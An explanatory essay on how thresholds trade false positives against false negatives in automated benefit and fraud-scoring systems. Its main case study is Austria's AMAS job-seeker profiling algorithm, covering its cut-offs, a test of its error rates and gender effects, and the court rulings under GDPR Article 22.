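# False positives and false negatives in automated benefit systems: who sets the thresholds and who pays for the errors

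## The two kinds of error and how a threshold trades them

Many governments use automated systems to sort benefit claimants. Some systems score claims for signs of fraud or mistake and send those with high scores to investigators. Others estimate how soon an unemployed person will find work, and the employment office uses the estimate to decide whether to give them training. The methods range from a points formula that a clerk could work out by hand to machine learning, but nearly all of them use a cut-off, or threshold, to turn a number into a decision. The system acts on people on one side of the threshold and does nothing about those on the other.

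An automated benefit system can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it acts against someone it should have left alone, by flagging an honest claim, withholding support from a person who needed it, or stopping a payment that was due. A false negative occurs when it fails to act on a case it should have, so the agency pays a wrong claim or supports someone who would have managed without help. Companies face the same errors when they decide which requests an AI model should refuse. Refusing a harmless question is a false positive, and answering a dangerous one is a false negative. For a given model, moving the cut-off makes one error less common and the other more common, so choosing the cut-off also means choosing who bears the errors.

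### What "positive" means

These definitions are based on what happens to the person, because researchers in neighbouring fields use "positive" to mean opposite things. In fraud detection, a positive is a case suspected of fraud. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes a commercial tool, Fraud Detect, that scores applications for US unemployment, food and health benefits using administrative records, social media, credit reports and housing records. It automatically denies or suspends applications that look fraudulent. A false positive in that system is an honest applicant whose benefits are denied or suspended, which fits the definition above.

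The terms are used less consistently in job-seeker profiling. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Austria's employment service scored people on their chance of re-employment, which the short-term version defined as at least 90 days of work within seven months. A "positive" in that system is someone who will probably find work and so supposedly needs less help. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies German job-seekers and uses "positive" for people in need. A needy person overlooked by its model is a false negative in that paper but a false positive in the sense used here, because the person goes without support.

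In studies of eligibility the labels are reversed again, because "positive" tends to mean "judged eligible". *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk 2008) uses "false negative" for an eligible person who never gets a benefit. UNHCR's aid-targeting guide, *Robustness and Sensitivity analysis*, likewise counts wrongly excluded people as false negatives and wrongly included people as false positives. A reader who carries a "false positive rate" from one of these literatures into another can misidentify who was harmed. From here on, "false positive" always means an action against someone the system should have left alone, whatever a source calls it.

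### A worked example

Suppose 2% of 100,000 benefit claims are wrong, meaning the claimant asked for more than the rules allow, through fraud or honest mistake. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind the system looks for, and it gives 2,000 wrong claims and 98,000 correct ones. A model scores every claim, and the agency can choose between two cut-offs. The low one flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, while the high one flags 50% of the wrong claims and 1% of the correct ones.

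| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims caught | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims missed (false negatives) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Correct claims flagged (false positives) | 9,800 | 980 |
| Correct claims left alone | 88,200 | 97,020 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 14% | 51% |
| False positive share | 9.8% | 0.98% |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of cases deserving action that the system caught, which was 1,600 of 2,000 at the low threshold. The false positive rate is the share of cases not deserving action that the system flagged, 9,800 of 98,000. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved action, 1,600 of 11,400. The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group, flagged or not.

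Most arguments about such systems depend on which of these numbers someone quotes. At the low threshold, an agency can truthfully report that it flags only one honest claimant in ten, and a critic can truthfully reply that 86% of the people it flags did nothing wrong. The two figures differ so much because the base rate of wrong claims is low. If only 0.5% of claims were wrong, the same model at the same threshold would catch 400 of them and flag 9,950 correct ones, and precision would fall to about 4%. The number of cases also matters. *Complexity errors and administrative burdens* (2024) points out that a process with a low risk of error can still produce many errors if it handles enough cases. Here, even the strict threshold leaves 980 people to sort out a problem they did not cause.

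Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is the figure outsiders hear most often and probably the least useful one. The low threshold scores 89.8% and the high one 98.02%, but an agency that flagged nobody would score 98%, because accuracy counts every error alike. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that choosing a model by its accuracy amounts to assuming that a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They also surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and at two of the three, more than half of the papers used accuracy.

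### What a mistake costs

Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 8,820 people a wrongful flag but misses 600 more wrong claims. That is 14.7 fewer people wrongly flagged for each additional miss, so the high threshold is better unless a missed claim is more than about 14.7 times as harmful as a wrongful flag. The model can't be used to determine how the two harms compare.

The comparison generalises to any single case. Suppose a claim has probability p of being wrong. Write C_FP for the cost of one false positive and C_FN for the cost of one false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the claim, the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the system leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

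(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, that is, when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This agrees with the worked example. The low threshold flags 9,420 claims that the high one doesn't, and 600 of them (6.4%) are wrong. If a miss costs 14.7 times as much as a wrongful flag, the formula gives 1/15.7, which is also 6.4%. At that ratio, the agency should be indifferent between flagging these claims and not flagging them.

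*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for machine learning and notes that it can be right to act on the less probable possibility. For example, a card company may sensibly block a very large payment that is most likely legitimate. Costs need not be money, and they can differ from case to case, as they do with the size of the payment. Elkan also sets a condition that is important for benefits: a wrong decision must cost more than the right one would have in the same case. Otherwise, the cheapest policy is to treat everybody the same way. If an agency counts only its own cash, refusing an entitled claimant costs it nothing, so C_FP is zero, the threshold drops to zero, and the rule is to flag every claim. A card company that blocks a good transaction annoys a paying customer, but a benefit office has no such customer, so the claimant's loss counts only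 if someone includes it in the calculation.

The idea of weighing the two errors is older than machine learning. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) observed that a test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, and that these "two sources of error can rarely be eliminated completely". (If the hypothesis is "this claim is in order", rejecting it when it is true is a false positive.) They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, and said that the answer depends on the consequences, including whether the punishment is death or a fine. They held that mathematics could only show how to control the risks, and left the investigator to strike the balance. Unlike Elkan, they set a ceiling on the false positive rate, say one in a hundred, and then looked for the rule that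 would catch the most false hypotheses under it. The high threshold in the example would meet such a ceiling. But the ceiling takes no account of the base rate, and with 98,000 correct claims it still permits about as many wrongful flags as deserved ones.

### Reading a threshold backwards

Outsiders often know the threshold but not the costs behind it. They can work out the cost ratio it implies, because a threshold t is the right choice only if C_FP / C_FN = t / (1 − t). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with prostate biopsies. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If his threshold were 50%, he would be treating the two as equally bad. By the same arithmetic, an agency that stops payments only when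 a claim is more than 90% likely to be wrong is behaving as if one wrongful stop were as bad as nine missed wrong claims.

Linking a threshold to the relative weight of the two errors requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 70% of the claims scored 0.7 turn out to be wrong. Many scores aren't calibrated. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening case in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the right cut-off is one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40%, but an overconfident model, which pushes its estimates towards the extremes, puts their risk at 22.9%, below the cut-off. The better threshold would have reduced expected loss by 17.4%, but with this model the whole reduction disappears. On the model's scale, a score of one third corresponds to a real risk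 of about 44%. An observer who took the cut-off at face value would therefore infer that a miss counted twice as much as a false alarm, when in effect it counted about 1.26 times as much.

A change in the base rate also makes scores misleading as probabilities. Developers often train models on samples in which rare cases are far more common than in real life. Elkan shows how to correct for this by multiplying a score's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, provided that wrong claims and correct claims each look the same in both populations. A score of 0.7 from a model trained on half wrong and half correct claims has odds of 2.33. Where only 2% of claims are wrong, the corrected odds are about 0.048, so the real probability is under 5%, about a fifteenth of the original score.

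Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A model that gave every claim in the example a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish one claim from another. A score also doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that for one fixed cost ratio, it is enough that cases scored above the cut-off have a true risk above it and cases scored below have a true risk below it. An agency whose score ranks people well but gives unreliable risk estimates can therefore test cut-offs on cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

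Some cut-offs are set by capacity rather than by a judgement about how harmful each error is. An office with 500 places on a course, or enough investigators for 1,000 files, works down the list from the highest score until it reaches that number. In the *Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues treat such quotas as a different kind of problem, because the decision about one person then depends on everyone else's score. Computing t / (1 − t) for the last person selected still gives the relative weight that the quota puts on the two errors, though quite possibly nobody chose that weight.

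### The economics of targeting

Development economists met the same errors in anti-poverty programmes that used no scoring models. Cornia and Stewart (1993), in *Two errors of targeting*, called them E-mistakes (excess coverage), where benefits reach people who are not poor, and F-mistakes (failure of the programme's main purpose), where some of the poor get nothing. An F-mistake is a false positive in the sense used here, and an E-mistake is a false negative. They studied food programmes in nine countries and concluded that universal benefits did better than precise targeting in most cases. A universal programme is equivalent to setting the cut-off for refusal so strictly that the agency refuses no one. Under the cost rule, this is the best policy when leaving out a poor person is so much worse than a wasted payment that even the applicants who look best off should be paid.

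Kleven and Kopczuk (2011) separate eligible people who apply and are refused from eligible people who never apply, a group that Cornia and Stewart's pair of errors does not single out. In their model, the agency cannot see an applicant's true situation and has to test for it with interviews, documents or a medical opinion. More testing gives a more precise estimate, so the agency less often rejects clearly eligible applicants or makes awards to clearly ineligible ones. Testing also takes applicants' time and money, and people apply only if their chance of an award is worth the trouble. For a government that wants to guarantee a minimum income to as many deserving people as possible on a limited budget, they find that every optimal programme short of a universal one is highly complex and that some eligible people do not apply.

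Eligible people who don't apply lose money they are entitled to, just as wrongly refused claimants do, but they never receive a score, so they don't appear in tables like the one above. Surveys don't distinguish them well from wrongly refused claimants either, because they usually show only that an eligible person has no benefit. For people who do apply, Kleven and Kopczuk cite an estimate for US disability insurance that puts the award error rate at about 20% and the rejection error rate at about 60%, which suggests that neither error is rare even with human examiners and medical files.

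Economists disagree about how much non-take-up matters. Lecture slides from MIT include the view that eligibility rules already settle who should have the money, so full take-up is the goal and any hassle is a burden to remove. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, hassle is partly useful because it helps sort applicants. A separate objection is that counting errors ignores the amounts paid. *Exclusion and Inclusion Errors*, from the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, describes a hypothetical programme that pays out $30, of which $12 reaches the poor. The transfers are too small to lift anyone over the poverty line, but they close 30% of the gap between poor people's incomes and that line. A count of people rightly or wrongly included would not show this reduction.

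### Levers other than the threshold

The calculations so far change only the cut-off and keep the model and everything that happens after a flag the same. An agency can also improve the model, make the consequences of a flag less severe, or make mistakes easier to correct.

Only improving the model can reduce both errors at once. If a better model caught 60% of the wrong claims in the example while flagging 0.5% of the correct ones, misses would fall from 1,000 to 800 and wrongful flags from 980 to 490. Whether an agency can get such a model depends largely on its data. *AI Mismatches* rates Fraud Detect as a tool that needs excellent performance because of how denials affect people, and that may struggle to reach it with the records it uses. Asking claimants for more information improves the data, but each extra form drives some eligible people away, which is the problem Kleven and Kopczuk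 identified.

Improving a model's predictions can also help less than screening more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare these two ways of finding more of the worst-off job-seekers. In their mathematical model, a small increase in screening helps at least as much as a small improvement in prediction across most of the range where real systems operate. Those systems typically explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Data on hundreds of thousands of German job-seekers gave a similar picture, and the advantage of screening more people grew when the changes were larger. The result depends on the assumption that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. If that error is given a cost of zero, the cost rule sets the threshold at 1, which means help is never withheld and only the budget limits it. The assumption is reasonable for an offer of counselling, but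 not for a fraud investigation, where the extra people screened are the ones harmed.

Making the consequence of a flag milder lowers C_FP directly. Suppose a missed wrong claim costs €1,000. If a flag suspends payments and does €500 of harm to an honest claimant, the low threshold costs €5.3 million in total and the high one €1.49 million. If a flag only triggers a letter asking for a payslip, at €50 of trouble, the low threshold costs €890,000 and the high one about €1.05 million, so the low threshold is now better. The model and its error rates are the same in both cases. An agency that softens the consequence can reasonably flag more people, but there is a danger that it will lower the threshold on the promise of a mild letter and later go back to suspending payments.

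This choice also depends on who bears the harm. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an idealised firm that screens applicants, some of whom cheat, using audits that sometimes wrongly flag honest ones. Frequent checks with mild penalties can deter cheating as well as rare checks with harsh ones. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses harsh penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less. The model does not describe an actual benefit office, but an office that keeps the recovered money and bears none of the distress has much the same incentive as the firm.

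Making errors easier to correct, through appeals or caseworkers who can override the system, also reduces the harm from false positives, but only for people whose cases someone reopens. The work this takes depends on the threshold. UNHCR's guide warns that high exclusion overloads the appeal process and brings hidden staff costs. If every wrongly flagged person in the example appealed and each case took half an hour, the high threshold would require 490 hours of staff time and the low one 4,900. People whose wrong claims went through have no reason to complain, so an agency that learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals will hear about almost none of its false negatives. It will also miss some false positives, because appeals take time and paperwork, the same things that keep some eligible people from applying.

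## Austria's job-seeker profiling: errors steered into the supported middle group

In 2015, Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began planning a new way to group its clients. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) traces the plan to the aftermath of the 2009 crisis, when long-term unemployment stayed high even as the economy recovered, and the agency thought its training and job schemes achieved too little for their cost. The agency hired a research firm, Synthesis Forschung, to predict each client's chance of finding work. The resulting system, the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS, "labour-market chances assistance system"), is better known in Austria as the "AMS algorithm". The agency announced it in October 2018, tested it, and planned to require advisers nationwide to use it from January 2021. The data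 protection authority banned it before then, so it never ran nationwide.

Most countries that profile job seekers do it to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early. Austria planned to concentrate help on people with middling chances of finding work, which Eppel and colleagues describe as unique internationally. The employment agency expected people with good chances to find work anyway, and it thought people with poor chances were too far from a job for expensive programmes to make much difference. Support would therefore shrink for both groups, and someone wrongly placed in either could lose help.

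### How AMAS sorted people

AMAS made two forecasts for each client. The short-term forecast was the chance of at least three months' unsubsidised work within the next seven months. The long-term forecast was the chance of at least six months' unsubsidised work within the next two years.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High chances (A) | Short-term chance of 66% or more | Less counselling and a short list of cheaper measures, such as job-search training |
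| Middle chances (B) | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and the full range of programmes |
| Low chances (C) | Long-term chance below 25% | A voluntary outside centre with advice, workshops and help with health problems; few costly programmes |

AMS explained in a text for clients that the outside centre would free its own advisers' time for people with a medium chance of finding work. It called the score a "second opinion", and the adviser still made the final decision.

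Each chance was the share of similar past clients who had met the relevant target. Synthesis sorted past clients into small subgroups by thirteen characteristics, including gender, age, nationality, education, health, childcare duties, occupation and work record. If 40% of a subgroup had met the short-term target, a new client with the same characteristics got a short-term chance of 40%. Where a subgroup was too small, the method dropped characteristics until the subgroup was large enough. The agency's published regression coefficients, which drew most of the criticism, only approximate this procedure.

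Clients have different records and stay unemployed for different lengths of time, so the agency needed many versions of the calculation. Synthesis made separate versions for people with a full four-year work record, people with gaps in it, people with a "migration background" and young adults. It made two forecasts for each group at the start of unemployment, every three months up to two years, and at 30, 36 and 48 months. Two forecasts for four groups at twelve points in time make 96 models. None took account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing, as Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), noted.

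Some people bypassed the cut-offs. Anyone with a job offer went into the high group, and anyone under 18 into the middle one. People aged 18 to 24 could be placed in the high group, but the agency moved those whose forecasts fell in the low group up to the middle one. Eppel and colleagues link this to a training guarantee for under-25s that Austria introduced in 2017.

A false positive in this system is a person who loses the middle group's support by mistake. This is someone in the high group who doesn't find work within the seven months, or someone in the low group who would have found lasting work. Studies of AMAS count finding work as "positive", so they also call the high-group error a false positive but call the low-group error a false negative. Here, false negatives are people who stay in the middle group by mistake. The agency spends money on them although they would have managed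 alone or, by its own reasoning, it can't help them much.

A wrongly sorted person loses access to support, though access doesn't guarantee a place on a programme. Between 2013 and 2017, on average 3.7% of eligible unemployed people were in agency-commissioned training courses, 1.7% had a wage subsidy, 0.8% were in a job-creation scheme and 0.6% had a course subsidy. Most members of the middle group would have got more of an adviser's time and a better chance of a place.

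### Two explanations for the same cut-offs

There are two public accounts of where the 66% and 25% cut-offs came from. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) examines documents that the agency, Synthesis, ministries and public watchdogs released between December 2017 and August 2019. According to that study, Synthesis's method paper, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), gives a purely statistical reason, which is that the firm chose the cut-offs that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people who found work for whom the model had predicted that, and specificity is the share of people who didn't find work for whom the model had predicted that.

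In April 2019 the agency's president gave another reason in reply to questions from Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment. The president said the agency had deliberately set the cut-offs so that errors and unclear cases would fall into the middle group and fewer people would lose support through misclassification.

A short calculation shows where the statistical method would put the high group's cut-off. Suppose a share π of N job seekers meet the short-term target. Someone lowers the cut-off slightly, so that it takes in n more people whose chance of finding work is p. Of these, np will find work and n(1 − p) won't. Sensitivity rises by np / Nπ and specificity falls by n(1 − p) / N(1 − π), so the sum improves as long as

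p / π > (1 − p) / (1 − π), that is, as long as p > π.

By this method, lowering the cut-off improves the result until it reaches people whose chance of finding work equals the base rate. With calibrated scores, 66% is therefore the best cut-off only if about 66% of job seekers find three months' work within seven months.

The available figures are lower. In the Viennese data used by *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, 34% of young job seekers met the short-term target. Eppel and colleagues rebuilt the forecasts for people unemployed anywhere in Austria between 2014 and 2017, and only 13.3% fell into the high group, even with a lower cut-off of 55%. If everyone in that group had been certain to find work and everyone else had had a chance just under 55%, the overall rate would still have been only about 61%, so the real rate must have been well below that. One cut-off also can't be best for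 all 96 models, because people who have just lost a job find work far more often than people who have been looking for two years. The 66% cut-off looks more like a decision to keep the high group small, which fits the agency's later account. It is also possible that Synthesis calculated it on a favourable population, such as new clients with full work records, and then applied it to everyone.

There is less evidence on the low group's cut-off, but it points the same way. The statistical method would set that cut-off at the share of people who find six months' work within two years. Eppel and colleagues don't report that share, but about 40% of the non-participants they compared with people in training were in unsubsidised work on a given date three years later, so it is probably well above the 25% cut-off. If so, the low group is smaller than it would be under the statistical method.

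The cost rule turns these cut-offs into weights for the two errors. For the high group, 0.66 / 0.34 is about 1.9, so the agency was acting as if leaving one person without needed help was 1.9 times as bad as helping one person who would have managed alone. For the low group, the cut-off is a 75% chance of not finding lasting work, and 0.75 / 0.25 gives a ratio of 3. If the agency had used the Viennese base rate of 34% as the high cut-off, the ratio would have been about 0.5, making wrongly leaving a person without help half as bad as wasting a place. Maximising sensitivity plus specificity also assigns a relative weight to the two errors, and that weight depends on how many people find work. The agency's cut-offs were more protective than that, although in its reply, as Allhutter and colleagues report it, the agency indicated which error it considered worse but not by how much.

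These ratios hold only if the scores are calibrated, which is in some doubt. Eppel and colleagues had no access to the agency's own calculations, so they estimated job-seekers' chances by regression. To get groups similar in size and make-up to those AMAS produced, they had to lower the high cut-off from 66% to 55% and raise the low one from 25% to 30%. This would be expected if the AMAS scores were too extreme, since a subgroup with few past clients will sometimes have a very high or very low share by chance, but differences between the two data sets might explain the adjustment equally well. With the regression's cut-offs, the ratios fall to about 1.2 and 2.3.

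AMAS set its cut-offs at fixed probabilities of employment, so the size of its groups would have changed with the labour market. Poland instead adjusted its cut-offs to put a fixed share of job seekers in each group.

### A test on young job seekers in Vienna

Outsiders couldn't test AMAS itself, but the agency had published coefficients for the young-adult version. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* used them to rebuild that model and apply it to people whose outcomes were known. The data covered 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014, with their survey answers linked to official employment records. The study used 70% of them to train alternative models and the other 30%, about 200 people, for testing. Young people couldn't be placed in the low group, so the test covers only the line between the high and middle groups.

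| At the 66% cut-off | Rebuilt AMAS model | Newly trained regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| False positive rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The test set held roughly 70 people who found work and 135 who didn't. The rebuilt model put about 20 of them in the high group, and about half of those found work. The other ten or so would have gone without support they needed. Of the 180 or so in the middle group, about 60 found work. An accuracy of 0.67 is hardly better than the roughly 0.66 the agency would get by putting everyone in the middle group.

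The agency's documentation gives a precision of 73%, compared with 50% in Vienna. The Viennese figure is also too low for the cut-off, because if everyone in the high group really had at least a 66% chance, about two-thirds or more of them should have found work. With only 20 people in the group, luck alone could shift the precision by about 20 points either way. But the researchers got similar scores when they ran the model on the whole sample, where the high group would have had about 70 members, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. At a ratio of 1.9 to 1, rightly keeping ten people out of the programmes doesn't make up for wrongly keeping out nine or ten. For this sample, supporting everyone would have been the better policy by the agency's own implied standard.

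Some of the "correct" and "wrong" labels are uncertain because advisers were already giving out support in 2014. Someone who got a job because of a course appears in the data as able to manage without help, while someone whom a course kept from applying for jobs for several months appears as needing it. Eppel and colleagues found that this second effect, which economists call lock-in, was considerable in the early period of training and job creation. The two effects bias the measured precision in opposite directions.

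Retraining improved the model little. The new regression correctly identified twice as many people who didn't need help, but it also almost doubled the number who needed help but were wrongly put in the high group. Both models ranked people about equally well. Given one person who found work and one who didn't, each gave the higher score to the one who found work about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Similar systems elsewhere do about as well.

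Of the measures in the table, an agency trying to save money would worry most about recall, because 85% of the young people who found work would have stayed in the middle group and drawn on its counselling and courses. A job seeker would look at the false positive rate and the precision, because taking an unneeded course does a person little harm, while missing a needed one may leave them without a job. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* combines these concerns in the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, and finds that cut-offs lower than 66% score better. Equal weight is again a choice about whose losses count, and a cut-off that low would give up the protection that the agency said it wanted. Clients' interests also conflict with each other when places are limited, because giving a place to somebody who doesn't need it means another client goes without.

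The errors also fell mostly on women. In 2018, critics feared that AMAS would push women into the low group, because the published model subtracted 0.14 for being female. The young-adult version adds 0.20 for being female, but it also subtracts 1.05 for care duties, which it counts only for women. The agency's president defended this by saying that care duties had hardly any effect on men's job prospects. Young women in the Viennese test set found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, but the rebuilt model placed them in the high group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, women were also 19 points more likely than men to be in that group. Since the overall false positive rate was only 7%, nearly all of the ten or so people wrongly denied support must have been women. A system that withdraws help from both the low and high groups can hurt women by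 underrating their chances and also by overrating them.

The researchers tried several corrections, one of which adjusts the predictions for each gender separately so that the error rates match. It narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 19 points to 4, but the overall false positive rate rose from 7% to 11%, and precision dropped to 0.38. These figures imply that the rate for women fell from about 19% to 14% and the rate for men rose from almost nothing to about 10%, so most of the narrowing came from more false positives among men.

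### What precision leaves out

When Synthesis described its model in 2018, the only performance figures it gave were for precision. They ran from 80% to 84% for the high group and from 81% to 91% for the low group, for nine selected populations, with no figure for the middle group. Allhutter and colleagues illustrate the trouble with this using two imaginary models that have the same precision. Scaled to 100 people, 30 of whom belong in the high group, their example works out like this:

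| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People placed in the high group | 30 | 10 |
| Correctly placed | 24 | 8 |
| Wrongly placed (false positives) | 6 | 2 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 6 | 22 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 76% |

The 80% figure alone doesn't show whether the agency supports 6 people who don't need help or 22. It also doesn't show how many people lose help by mistake, which depends on the size of the group and is three times as high under the first model.

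An agency can also easily improve precision by moving the cut-offs until only the surest cases remain in the high and low groups and the doubtful ones go to the middle, for which nobody publishes a figure. Allhutter and colleagues note that the agency wanted both robust precision for the outer groups and errors concentrated in the middle. The same cut-offs protect job seekers and make the published numbers look good, so they don't show which aim mattered more.

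The figures then appeared in official reports. Austria's Ombudsman Board, asked to look into AMAS, accepted that the model left out soft skills but cited evaluations showing a precision of 80% to 85%. An OECD comparison of profiling systems lists an accuracy figure for Austria, but Allhutter and colleagues couldn't establish whether it was accuracy or precision.

Precision for the low group can also hide errors that the system itself causes. A person who goes to the cheaper outside centre may stay unemployed when a proper programme would have got them into work, and the forecast will then be recorded as correct. Allhutter and colleagues describe this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. The Ombudsman Board raised a related objection: if the model correctly predicted poor chances, the agency's past support hadn't improved those people's chances. That could be because nothing would have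 helped them, as the agency supposed, or because they had got the wrong help.

### Predicting need and predicting benefit

A forecast of whether someone will find work doesn't show how much a programme would improve their chance, which is what an agency with limited places needs to know. In its 2019 leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, Austria's social ministry (BMASGK) promised that a recognised research institute would observe the introduction of AMAS and report regularly, but the ban interrupted this plan. Eppel and colleagues, economists at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, published the first systematic check of the agency's premise in January 2025.

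They used data from 2014 to 2017, when advisers assigned programme places without AMAS scores. They sorted the unemployed from those years into the groups AMAS would have put them in. On average, 27.8% fell into the low group, 58.8% into the middle and 13.3% into the high. Then they matched each person who entered a programme with up to four similar people who had been unemployed for about as long and did not enter one that month. They matched people on health, education, past earnings, fifteen years of work history and many other details. The outcome was whether people had unsubsidised jobs three years later.

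| Programme | Middle group: with / without | Gain | Low group: with / without | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training commissioned by the agency | 50.5% / 46.0% | +4.5 points | 23.8% / 21.5% | +2.3 points |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 53.9% / 48.3% | +5.7 points | 27.6% / 21.1% | +6.5 points |
| Job creation in public and non-profit bodies | 43.1% / 38.7% | +4.4 points | 24.0% / 18.4% | +5.6 points |
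| Wage subsidies to private employers | 66.1% / 47.8% | +18.3 points | 49.0% / 25.1% | +23.9 points |

(The gains are the published ones, so rounding makes some differ by a tenth of a point from the shares.)

For three of the four programmes, people in the low group gained at least as much as people in the middle. The agency's assumption holds up only for the training it commissions itself, though that was its largest programme. Wage subsidies are harder to judge, because an employer may take the subsidy for somebody it would have hired anyway. Eppel and colleagues therefore also compared subsidised workers with unemployed people who found an unsubsidised job in the same month. In that comparison, the gain shrank to 1 point in the middle group and nothing in the low group. An older Austrian study estimated that about half of subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. On that basis, the midpoint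 of the two comparisons is a gain of roughly 10 points for the middle group and 12 for the low group. Without a subsidy, employers are probably more likely to hire people with better prospects, which would further increase the low group's advantage.

Matching can only account for differences that the records contain, so it may miss an adviser picking the keenest client for a course after a conversation. The results describe people whom advisers chose, so the low group as a whole might gain less than its participants did. Eppel and colleagues also don't weigh the effects on employment against the cost of each programme, or compare the programmes with the outside centre that the agency planned for the low group. Even so, the agency's case for moving money required programmes to work clearly worse for people with poor job prospects, and there was no sign of that in most programmes.

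If AMAS had been perfectly accurate, it would have put only people who were not going to find lasting work in the low group. By the figures in the table, 100 job-creation places would still have added between five and six jobs in that group, compared with between four and five in the middle group. Taking the places away from the low group would therefore have been the wrong decision even though each forecast was right. Error rates would count all these people as correctly classified, yet each person whom a programme would have helped into work lost out by being put in the low group. Moving the cut-off from 25% to 20% would have put fewer people in that position, but no cut-off above zero would have solved the problem, because the score measured a person's chance of finding work rather than how much a programme would improve it.

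Eppel and colleagues cite a study of a Kentucky profiling system as earlier evidence that profiling scores can fail in this way. It found little systematic relation between a person's score and how much the programme helped them. Eppel and colleagues suggest that agencies predict programme effects directly. In a Swiss simulation, rules that assigned each person to the programme with the largest estimated effect did significantly better than advisers, who did about as well as random assignment. Predicting effects requires good data on who took part in which programme and what happened afterwards. Effects also differed a lot between subgroups inside each of AMAS's groups, so three categories would be too few in any case.

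### Article 22 and the courts

The legal dispute was about whether the agency was allowed to compute the scores and who really made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

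In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued that the law on the employment service described the agency's tasks only in general terms and did not authorise profiling, which creates new information about people. It also saw a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but the authority considered this safeguard too weak because the guidelines were not binding in a way outsiders could check. It later argued in court that advisers might routinely adopt the score if consultations became shorter.

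The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It held that the law listed the data the agency could use and tied them to its tasks, and that a calculated chance had no special legal status compared with an adviser's own assessment of the same facts. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. It left the question of whether advisers would rubber-stamp the scores in practice to another case.

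The data protection authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. It agreed that the agency had a sufficient legal basis under the general rules, including for health data, because helping people into work is a substantial public interest, but it disagreed with the lower court about Article 22. Two weeks earlier the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, even if a person signs off on the final decision, when the recipient relies on the score decisively. Banks had done so, refusing nearly all applicants with poor scores. As Eppel and colleagues explain, the lower court now had to establish whether the calculated chances largely determined the advisers' decisions. If they did, Austria would need a separate law for AMAS.

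On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the score using additional information. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

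The ruling rests on the power the rules gave advisers. Nobody knows how often they would have used it in daily work, because the compulsory nationwide phase never began. In a Swiss experiment that Eppel and colleagues cite, giving advisers access to a support system didn't significantly change what they did, which suggests that advisers can also err by ignoring statistics. In Austria, the Ombudsman Board reported that advisers rated clients' chances lower than the software did. Such overrides would have moved some people from the high group into the middle, where they gained support, and others from the middle into the low group, where they lost it.

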